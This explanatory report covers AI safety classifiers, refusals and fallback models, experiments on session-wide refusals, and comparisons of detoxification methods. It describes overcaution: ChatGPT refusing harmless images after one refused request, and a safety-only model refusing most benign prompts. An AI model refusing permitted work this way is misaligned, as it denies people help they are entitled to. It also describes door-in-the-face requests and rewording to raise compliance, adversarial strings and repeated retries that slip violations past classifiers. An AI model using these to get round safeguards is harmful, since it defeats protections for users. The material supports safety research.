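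The most direct remedy is to remove the flagged text. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or to clear the history. Clearing the history discards everything the model had learned about the task, which may be hours of work in a coding session. Removing one message loses less, but the developer has to find the right one, and the classifier may have reacted to a file or a search result.

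An operator can also have the classifier read less of the conversation. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows developers how to mark the parts that Amazon's guardrail should check, for example only the most recent message. Text that was flagged earlier can't trigger another flag if it is left unmarked. But the guardrail then lacks the kind of context that Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier to use.

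### Falling back to another model

In 2025, Anthropic's sample code for handling a refusal reset the conversation. The company now recommends fallback, which lets the user keep the conversation and still get an answer, but each step has a drawback.

#### Handing over the request

When a classifier declines a request, the API runs the same request on another model. By default, Anthropic chooses that model based on the kind of content flagged, but developers can instead name up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 if they involve cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they involve biology. Anthropic uses the same approach for Claude Fable 5.2.

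The user gets a weaker answer and waits longer for it, because the first words can't appear until one model has declined and another has started. The fallback model also has its own classifiers, which may block the request. If that model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. Anthropic therefore warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for heavy traffic.

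Some flags have no fallback. For example, if a prompt asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, the refusal stands and the developer has to change the prompt. This can surprise people, because the instruction may be an innocent "reasoning" field in a template that a program fills in.

#### Staying on the fallback model

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the model that answered, which avoids paying for a failed attempt on every turn. It does this for about an hour, using a stored fingerprint of the conversation instead of the messages themselves. Anthropic calls this "best-effort", so a developer has to be ready for requests to go to the original model again at any time.

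In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation, although Anthropic says that editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

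This step replaces repeated refusals with weaker answers. Someone who asks one flagged question about a poison and then wants help with a cover letter will get the letter from the weaker model. If the flag was correct, or if the classifier would have repeated it anyway, the user loses little. If it was a false flag that a second try would have cleared, the user loses the better model for the rest of the conversation because of a single mistake.

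#### Continuing a half-written answer

A streaming classifier may intervene when part of the answer is already on the screen. That text stays there, and the fallback model continues from it. The fallback model receives only the visible text, without the first model's reasoning or any unfinished instruction to a tool such as a search engine, so it has to guess how the first model would have continued.

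Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts from the beginning. The result is more consistent, but the user waits for a whole new answer. Starting over may also be safer if the generator had begun to drift toward flagged content, since the fallback model doesn't continue from the text that led to the flag.

#### Separate handling for each sub-agent

An AI agent may divide a job among several sub-agents, each with its own conversation. According to Bricken and colleagues, only the sub-agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model. This keeps one flag from downgrading the whole job.

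The work falls mainly on the developer, who has to set up fallback for every request. The setting doesn't carry over to calls that a program makes while running a tool, and one turn can produce several refusals if the main agent and its sub-agents are all flagged. Anthropic singles out retry code, which fails on the requests most likely to need a fallback if it resends them without one. Ordinary error monitoring won't reveal the problem because the API reports a refusal as a successful response.

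Fallback does not reduce the mismatch, because the first model's output or the user's request is as likely to trigger a flag as before. The share of Fable 5 sessions that fell back was a measure of that likelihood.

### Persistence within a ChatGPT session

Some evidence that a refusal can affect the rest of a session comes from ChatGPT. For *The Violation State* (2026), DeVilling ran 40 sessions by hand in its web interface on 14 November 2025, using GPT-5.1.

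In 30 of the 40 sessions, he uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. He then asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photograph, which ChatGPT had sometimes offered to make in earlier trials, but it refused that too. Next he asked for four harmless images (a modern kitchen, a cozy bedroom, an abstract pattern and a cup of coffee) and then for a short Python program. In the other ten sessions, he made the same five requests without the photograph or the refusals.

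| | After the refused requests | Control sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 29 of 30 refused | 0 of 10 |
| Bedroom | 29 of 30 refused | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 refused | 0 of 10 |
| Cup of coffee | 30 of 30 refused | 0 of 10 |
| All images | 116 of 120 refused | 0 of 40 |

ChatGPT wrote the Python program every time. The image requests within a session aren't independent, so the 120 refusals and successes are weaker evidence than they appear. But the difference between sessions is just as clear, since ChatGPT refused at least three of the four images in every test session and none in any control session.

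Starting a new chat cleared the problem, and DeVilling saw no sign that repeated violations made ChatGPT stricter with his account. Most users wouldn't know to start a new chat, though. ChatGPT's refusals cited a content policy violation in the harmless request, and only four sessions included a suggestion to start a new conversation. In 13 sessions, ChatGPT did identify the earlier requests as the probable cause. This may have been a guess, since a generator doesn't necessarily have access to the reasons for a separate filter's decision.

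DeVilling offers two explanations but tests neither. ChatGPT may set a flag for the session after a copyright violation and then block every image. Or the image filter may process the whole conversation again, including the photograph and the refusals, and misclassify the new request. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because four images got through and a simple flag should have blocked them.

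He also reports that the effect didn't fade over about ten minutes, but this is less certain. He didn't record times systematically in the first 20 sessions, and the refusals in his three time bands add up to 117, one more than the total.

A larger problem is that the control sessions had no photograph. If the filter reacted to the watermarked image itself, uploading it might have blocked the later pictures even without a refusal. A third group of sessions, with the photograph and a permitted question about it, would have shown whether the refusal mattered. The experiment also covers only one product, one kind of trigger and one day more than a year ago, and DeVilling could not see the system's internals. It shows that a whole session can go wrong, but not that a refusal is the cause or that other products behave the same way.

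### Whether generators imitate their own refusals

Testing whether a generator's own refusals lead to further refusals requires studying it without the classifier. Jordan (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The title refers to a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller.

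The main experiment used 60 questions asking for an unflattering opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of that question asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Jordan asked each of the 60 questions in four ways: directly, after the model had refused the larger version, after it had refused a large request on another subject, and after it had answered a harmless factual question on the same subject. Jordan ran each combination ten times. Two models from other companies judged every answer, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed.

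The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, compared with asking directly.

| Model | After an unrelated refusal | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | −18.5 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | −6.2 | +25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | −3.7 | +13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | −15.6 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | −10.5 | −2.2 |
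| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | −34.5 | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | −17.8 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | −24.0 | −23.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | −29.5 | −16.0 |

An earlier, unrelated refusal clearly lowered compliance on five models, made no clear difference on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. If generators simply imitated their earlier refusals, all nine models should have complied less.

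The effect of the harmless question is even harder to explain with that theory. The question lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the unrelated refusal. On these questions, much of the apparent effect of a refusal may therefore come from having any earlier exchange. The comparison isn't exact, because only the harmless question stayed on the subject. Jordan acknowledges that the experiment is missing a condition with a harmless question on another subject.

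#### Prompts from public benchmarks

The evidence for imitation is stronger on other prompts. Jordan also tested six of the models on benign and controversial requests from public benchmarks, choosing for each model the ones it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Asking a harmless question first made little difference. An unrelated refusal beforehand lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 points on all five models with at least 20 such prompts. These effect sizes are rough because each prompt ran only once per condition, and Opus 5 had just 30 prompts.

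Even this result may be due to the refused request rather than the refusal, because a model may become more cautious with someone who has just asked for something objectionable. Replacing the refusal with a neutral reply while keeping the request would separate the two effects. An earlier finding by Zeming Wei and colleagues, cited by Jordan, more directly supports an effect of refusals themselves. They found that adding invented examples of refusals to a prompt makes attacks on a model less successful.

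Whether a model refuses again seems to depend more on what the user asks for next than on the first refusal. Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the small opinion questions when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, so asking for less after a refusal helps with one model and hurts with the other. But Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Of the new versions, 263 produced no refusals in four tries, though this doesn't help a user who needs the instructions themselves.

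#### What the experiment leaves out

All these results concern refusals that the models wrote themselves. Jordan excluded classifier blocks, reasoning that no earlier message could change them, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice that old text in a conversation keeps triggering them. The omission matters most for Opus 5. In a first pass over 7,664 benchmark prompts, classifiers stopped 794 of its answers or requests and the model itself refused another 790, so about half of its refusals were of the kind Jordan excluded.

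Older figures that seem to show a much larger effect are very weak evidence of what a refusal itself does. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to draw unsafe answers from six others over five turns and succeeded in 54.7% of conversations on average. According to Jordan, the success rate was only 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. But those first refusals were not randomly assigned. Prompts that a model refuses at once are harder cases for the attacker, and the model would probably have resisted them later too. A first-turn refusal also uses up one of the attacker's five chances to succeed.

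### Why retries fail

The same kind of selection explains why regeneration, which ought to clear almost every flag, often doesn't. Suppose that 98% of prompts are easy, and the classifier flags 1% of the outputs they produce. The other 2% are hard. They keep drawing the generator toward flagged content, and the classifier flags 90% of their outputs. The average flag rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.0278,$$

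or about 2.8%. An operator who knew only this average, and assumed that it applied to every prompt, would expect four tries in a row to fail with a probability of $0.0278^4$, which is less than one in a million. The real figure is

$$0.98 \times 0.01^4 + 0.02 \times 0.90^4 \approx 0.013.$$

1.3% of prompts still fail after four tries, more than 20,000 times as many as the operator expected. Nearly all of them are hard prompts.

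| Tries | Prompts still failing | Expected from the average | Chance that the next try fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 59% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.08% | 89% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.00006% | 90% |

Every try in the example is independent, so no flag affects the next. The chance of a flag in the last column still rises from 2.8% for a new prompt to 59% after one flag and 89% after two, because a prompt that has been flagged is probably a hard one. A company that searched its logs for cascades would find this pattern even if it erased the conversation after every refusal. To test whether one refusal leads to more, it would need to vary the earlier messages deliberately, as DeVilling and Jordan did.

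Real refusals do seem to depend heavily on the prompt. Jordan took benign and controversial prompts that a model had refused once and asked each four more times. Among prompts with clear verdicts, the share that got both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A looser way of counting disputed verdicts raises that share to between 22% and 35%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even then most prompts had the same outcome on all four tries. These figures again exclude classifier blocks.

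In the example, the first retry provides most of the benefit, clearing more than 40% of the failures. The next two retries together clear less than a fifth of what remains. By the formula for regeneration, a hard prompt needs ten tries on average to pass, and 29 for a 95% chance of passing. Claude Code resends a request only once before showing the user an error, if the output filter halts the response before any visible text or tool call has begun.

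Stopping early is also safer because each regeneration gives a violation another chance to get past the classifier. If the hard prompts do lead to forbidden content, the chance that at least one violation gets through rises from 10% with one try to 34% with four. After a second flag, the operator has good reason to change the prompt or the model instead of sampling again.

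## Which remedy reduces the mismatch most

The ranking depends on whether one counts flags or the forbidden content that reaches users. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, about 2.8% of all images in instant mode were violations that got past the output check. In thinking mode, the one with the additional training, 6.7% broke the policy before any check. The check alone therefore let fewer violations through than the training alone. But the check had to block 19% of the images in instant mode and only 5% in thinking mode, so the training did far more to reduce correct flags. (The two modes also differ in other ways.)

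Few researchers can afford to retrain a frontier model several times to compare remedies, so most comparisons use small models. These comparisons measure toxicity (insults, threats and other abusive language).

### Three remedies on one generator

The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark of 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages. The generator continues each opening 25 times, for about 20 tokens, and a classifier scores every continuation from 0 to 1. Researchers report the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Both figures describe the worst of 25 tries, so they are much higher than they would be for a single continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 44% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean a 2.3% chance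 in any one.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested all three remedies on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. For training, they removed documents that scored above a limit on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and retrained the model from scratch. The strictest limit left 22% of the documents. For the separate classifier, they sampled up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. For guidance, they used PPLM, the early method that changes the generator's internal state at each token.

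| Remedy | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

The figures are the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The output filter reduced this share more than the training filter did, even though the comparison favoured the training filter. The training filter used Perspective API to select documents, and Perspective API also graded every continuation, while the output filter used a different classifier.

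PPLM's poor result may be due more to this generator than to guidance itself. Welbl and colleagues quote figures from earlier work in which PPLM cut the rate for toxic prompts on GPT-2 from 88% to 49%.

Two differences may explain why the output filter succeeded for Welbl and colleagues, while sampling again after a flag barely reduced harm in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues rolled the answer back by only about 40 tokens, so the generator continued from the text that had led to the flagged content, whereas Welbl and colleagues discarded the whole continuation. Welbl and colleagues also used a language model without chat training, which can continue a sentence in many different ways.

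#### What human raters saw

Automatic scores don't show whether people would find the text less toxic, so Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the annotators judged the text less toxic when a remedy was used, and methods with lower automatic scores mostly had lower human scores too.

The high scores that remained after strong intervention were much less reliable. Of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, annotators judged a much smaller share toxic than before, and with the strongest interventions most were false flags. This is expected, because a classifier with fixed error rates loses precision as toxic text becomes rarer.

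The false flags often involved the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the continuations the model trained on the most strictly filtered data produced with a score above 0.5. Lowering the scores further might therefore have removed harmless sentences about gay people without making the model any less abusive.

#### What the generator forgot

Filtering the training data had already produced a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model predicted real text about different groups, using a loss that rises as predictions get worse. Before filtering, the loss was nearly the same for Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. The original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, but filtering raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans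 than for text about any other ethnic group tested.

The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering also widened this gap. By automatic scoring, the filtered model still seemed to write toxic text more often after prompts in African-American English (22%) than after prompts in white-aligned English (14%), but annotators who rated 100 samples of each saw no clear difference.

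The output filter seemed much gentler, with an increase in loss of only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that this measure can hardly detect bias in a filter. If the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, then for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 attempts to write a 100-token passage about actresses. The loss can rise by at most $4.6/100 = 0.046$ per token, which looks negligible even though the filter has removed almost all such passages from the product's output. An operator would have to count the rejected texts by subject to notice the change.

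The training filter also made the model less capable in general. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and its loss on ordinary web text was about the same as that of an unfiltered model a third its size. But annotators still found its short continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

### Training against guidance

PPLM is now a weak representative of guidance. Ko and colleagues compared newer guidance methods, including RAD and SASA, with several kinds of training on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The training methods DAPT, PPO and Quark all change the model's weights. DAPT continues training on non-toxic text, and PPO uses reinforcement learning. In RAD and SASA, $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering.

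| Method | Remedy | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.1% | 6.6 |
| DAPT | Training | 9.3% | 31.2 |
| PPO | Training | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | Training | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| SASA, $\beta = 50$ | Guidance | 3.6% | 10.2 |
| RAD, $\beta = 100$ | Guidance | 3.3% | 7.5 |
| SASA, $\beta = 500$ | Guidance | 0.8% | 12.1 |

Quark, RAD and SASA at the lower strength reached almost the same toxicity, but RAD's text was by far the most fluent. At full strength, SASA was about as fluent as Quark and much less toxic. But guidance slows generation because it adds computation to every answer. The whole test took 2.1 hours without guidance, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with RAD, again in unoptimised code.

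Small differences in the toxicity column mean little, because Ko and colleagues took the training results from an earlier paper and Perspective API changes over time. In their figures, PPLM even raises the toxicity rate to 24.0%, more likely because the scoring changed than because of the method itself. The difference in fluency is better evidence, since perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective API.

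#### Finding the training text responsible

A newer training method, *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), did better than RAD. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted for slightly more. The researchers first tried deleting the documents that contributed most to toxic output and training again. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half lowered it by a third but made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

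IF-Guide scores single tokens instead, by how much more each one promotes toxic completions than harmless ones. It selects at most 2% of the training tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the worst ones, and trains the model to avoid them. If $T$ is the set of selected positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}).$$

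The first sum is the ordinary training loss, and minimizing it raises the probability of each token in the text. The second has the opposite sign, so the model reduces its loss by making the selected tokens less likely. Coalson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives both sums equal weight per token.

Tests on four small models, trained from scratch with up to a billion parameters each, compared IF-Guide with RAD, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and removal of toxic documents. Over all prompts, IF-Guide cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, compared with 3.6 to 4.7 for RAD and at most 1.6 for DPO. The results for one model, Pythia-1B, show that the reduction depends heavily on the prompts.

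| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.360 | 50.9% |
| Toxic documents removed | 0.500 | 0.250 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.660 | 0.215 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.275 | 0.048 | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.160 | 0.076 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide did best on toxic prompts and RAD on non-toxic ones, as they did with the other three models. IF-Guide came first overall because the test weighted both kinds of prompt equally. By the table's figures, RAD would come first if fewer than about 20% of prompts were toxic, as is likely in most products. That threshold drops to about 4% if the measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

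Ranking the remedies by accuracy gives yet another order. DPO, which helped least on toxic prompts, had the best accuracy, and IF-Guide had the worst. Most of IF-Guide's quality loss seems to come from using it throughout training. When Coalson and colleagues applied it to models that had already finished ordinary training, it still cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4%.

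Almost all of its computation happens before deployment. Scoring a billion training tokens with a billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one high-end GPU, or 7.5 hours with a smaller model and some shortcuts. RAD doesn't require scoring the generator's training data, but it runs its reward model for every answer.

### One guard, used both ways

The toxicity experiments don't measure over-refusal, because a model that only continues sentences doesn't refuse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies two remedies to a chat model, Qwen3-4B. The first trains the model with the team's guard as a reward. The second leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model with a streaming version of the guard, using Hu and colleagues' rollback and self-critique with the same 40-token buffer.

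The table gives the percentage of answers that two outside judges rated safe, with the model answering directly or reasoning first.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Direct: Qwen3-235B | Direct: WildGuard | Reasoning: Qwen3-235B | Reasoning: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 43.8 | 59.0 |
| Steered | 85.7 | 95.7 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 97.4 |
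| Trained for safety alone | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

When the model answered directly, steering and the balanced training were almost equally safe. The two judges' ratings differed by 10 to 12 percentage points for both versions, far more than the versions differed from each other. When the model reasoned first, both judges rated the trained version clearly safer.

This may be because the guard is slower to flag harm when the output includes reasoning. In a separate test on plain answers, about 86% of its first flags fell in the sentence where people thought the harm began. With reasoning included, it detected only 66.8% of harmful cases within the first 128 tokens. If a flag comes that late, rolling back 40 tokens may not return the generator to a point before the harm began.

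Training for safety alone looks best in the table, but the resulting model refuses almost everything, so no company could sell it as a general assistant. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the model's 96.6% refusal rate for direct answers covers all 2,210, it refused at least 135 of the benign prompts, or 64%.

The balanced version refused only 5.3% of prompts, or about 117. These could all have been harmful, or they could have included more than half of the benign prompts, so a developer can learn very little about over-refusal from the overall rate. The report gives no refusal rate for the steered version, which is a serious omission because that method's self-critique begins with an apology.

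Quality and speed are also hard to compare. The balanced training raised the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 13.7% to 16.6% with reasoning, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 55.9% to 51.2%. Steering raised a quality score from 50.0 to 66.4 for direct answers, but that score came from a different judge using a different method. Steering also makes users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 with reasoning, a delay that the trained model doesn't add.

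### When the grader also steers

A remedy has an advantage when the classifier that guides it also grades the result, because it can benefit from that classifier's mistakes. Saglam and Kalogerias give an example, though they compared only methods that work during generation. In their main test, Perspective API both steered their method, TIDE, and graded its output, with the same threshold of 0.5. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's continuations had the same mean toxicity as those of RAD at a strength of 75 (0.122), but the share of prompts with a continuation above 0.5 was 0.3% for TIDE and 6.6% for RAD.

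TIDE was 22 times better on flag rate but no different on average score. It stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so it is specialised for avoiding flags. A company that steered its product with its own output classifier would see the same kind of improvement in its statistics, whether or not the text improved. TIDE kept its advantage under a different grader, so the advantage isn't merely an effect of the threshold.

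IF-Guide's results invite the same suspicion, because the classifier Detoxify chose the examples of toxic text that the method learned from and also graded the models. Coalson and colleagues graded the continuations again with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier for implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. For Pythia-1B, expected maximum toxicity fell by these factors:

| Method | Graded by Detoxify | Graded by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
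|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Toxic documents removed | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| RAD | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| IF-Guide | 5.0 | 2.2 |

IF-Guide still ranked first but kept less than half of its apparent benefit. Removing toxic documents, which also relied on Detoxify, lost its lead over DPO. But RAD's benefit shrank by nearly as much as IF-Guide's, even though RAD didn't use Detoxify in this way, so a shared classifier can't fully explain the drop. Subtle stereotypes may be harder to remove than swearing. RAD also lost its advantage on non-toxic prompts, where it scored 0.175 and IF-Guide scored 0.172.

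The Qwen team avoided grading with its own guard, but one of its judges wasn't fully independent. A version of Qwen3-235B had helped to label the data for the streaming guard, and a later version of the same model graded the steered answers. This may have favoured steering, but steering still didn't beat the balanced training.

### Ranking the remedies on five measures

These comparisons support the following scores. None of them covers all five measures for all three remedies.

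| Measure | Separate classifier | Guidance | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | No fewer on the first attempt | Fewer in the finished text | Fewer from the start |
| Violations judged by people | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Over-refusal | Not measured | Not measured | Very high or low, depending on the reward |
| Quality | Little visible change | Small loss with RAD, large with older methods | Varies from a slight gain to a clear loss |
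| Cost | Up to four generations per answer | Extra time or a delay for every answer | Paid again whenever the policy changes |

Training probably reduces flags the most, because it changes what the generator tends to write. Guidance can match it in the finished text, but a system that steers after a flag may still raise many flags during generation. An output filter reduces flags the least, although in the 2021 experiment it was the most effective at reducing toxicity in the text that users would have seen.

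The row on human judgement is the least informative, because only Welbl and colleagues had people rate the output of all three remedies. The row on quality doesn't show the large differences within each remedy, so the choice of method may matter more than the choice of remedy. RAD and GeDi are both forms of guidance, but GeDi's perplexity on GPT-2 Large was 60.0, while RAD's stayed below 10.1 at every strength tested. Preference training improved Pythia-1B's accuracy, while removing 78% of the training documents seriously damaged the 2021 model.

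Every experiment that tested the separate classifier used its weakest form and kept its accuracy fixed, so they can't show how much a better classifier would help. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% after Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. That figure didn't come from a comparison of remedies, but it is a larger proportional drop than many of the training methods achieved on toxicity.

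### From insults to rare, severe harm

Toxicity is common in these tests, while forbidden help with weapons is rare in ordinary traffic. This difference in frequency alone can change the value of a remedy. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.05% of allowed answers, and a new training method cuts violations to a fifth of their previous number.

| | Violations per 10,000 answers | Flags per 10,000 answers | Drop in flags |
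|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm, before | 2,000 | 1,904 | |
| Common harm, after | 400 | 385 | 80% |
| Rare harm, before | 1 | 5.9 | |
| Rare harm, after | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13% |

The method works equally well in both cases, but when harm is rare, most flags were false to begin with, and improving the generator can't remove those. Reducing violations could still be very valuable, since one successful request for help with a weapon may matter more than thousands of insults.

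The rarity of violations also makes the remedies hard to tell apart. If one remedy lets through 10 violations in a million answers and another lets through 5, the difference of 5 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.9. Developers therefore test for severe harms with prompts designed to provoke them. These tests measure resistance to attackers better than they measure what ordinary users experience.

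The evidence for using separate classifiers against attackers is stronger than the toxicity studies suggest. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the two classifiers stopped far more harmful answers than safety training did. The gap might be smaller with a generator trained more thoroughly against the same attacks. Coalson and colleagues found that training can help. They added strings of characters designed to provoke toxic text, which succeeded in about 40% of cases against both the original Pythia-410M and the version trained with DPO, but in 22% against the version trained with IF-Guide. They didn't run this attack on RAD.

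Model size is another difference. In the toxicity experiments, Coalson and colleagues trained their models from scratch on a billion tokens, and the larger models lost more fluency than the smaller ones. They attribute this to the small amount of training data and expect the method to scale well. Their fine-tuning results support this view up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still very small for a commercial chatbot. The general lessons about shared graders and unequal prompts probably carry over to frontier models, but the exact ranking of RAD, IF-Guide and DPO may well not.

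### Combining the remedies

Operators don't have to choose one remedy, and combinations often did best. In the 2021 experiment, the strictest training filter reduced the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation to 41%, the output filter reduced it to 31%, and the two together reduced it to 8%. To see whether the effects were independent, one can convert these into rates for a single continuation, assuming that all prompts are alike:

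$$q = 1-(1-P)^{1/25}.$$

This gives 7.8% per continuation for the original model, 2.1% with the training filter and 1.5% with the output filter. If each filter kept its proportional effect when combined with the other, the rate would be $2.1\% \times 1.5\% / 7.8\% \approx 0.4\%$, or about 9% over 25 continuations, which is very close to the measured 8%. The check is rough because real prompts differ, but the training filter doesn't seem to have made the output filter redundant.

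Adding PPLM to both filters left the rate at 8%. Adding it to the output filter alone had reduced the rate from 31% to 23%, so once both filters are in place, a third layer may be able to fix little of what remains.

IF-Guide and RAD also worked well together. On Pythia-1B, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.585 without either to 0.162 with RAD, 0.118 with IF-Guide and 0.038 with both. Combining IF-Guide with DPO was less reliable. It lowered toxicity on the three Pythia models but raised it slightly on Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.127 to 0.133. RAD corrects the output of whatever model it runs on, while a second round of training can undo some of the first.

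Combining remedies can help even when one makes another less accurate. The output check in ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode than in instant mode, but the violations it missed made up about 1.5% of all images in thinking mode, compared with 2.8% in instant mode.

The effect on innocent users is less certain, since each layer may reject harmless requests that the others would accept. A developer who adds a layer should therefore run the same harmless requests through the complete product before and after the change, and count every unanswered request, whichever layer rejected it.
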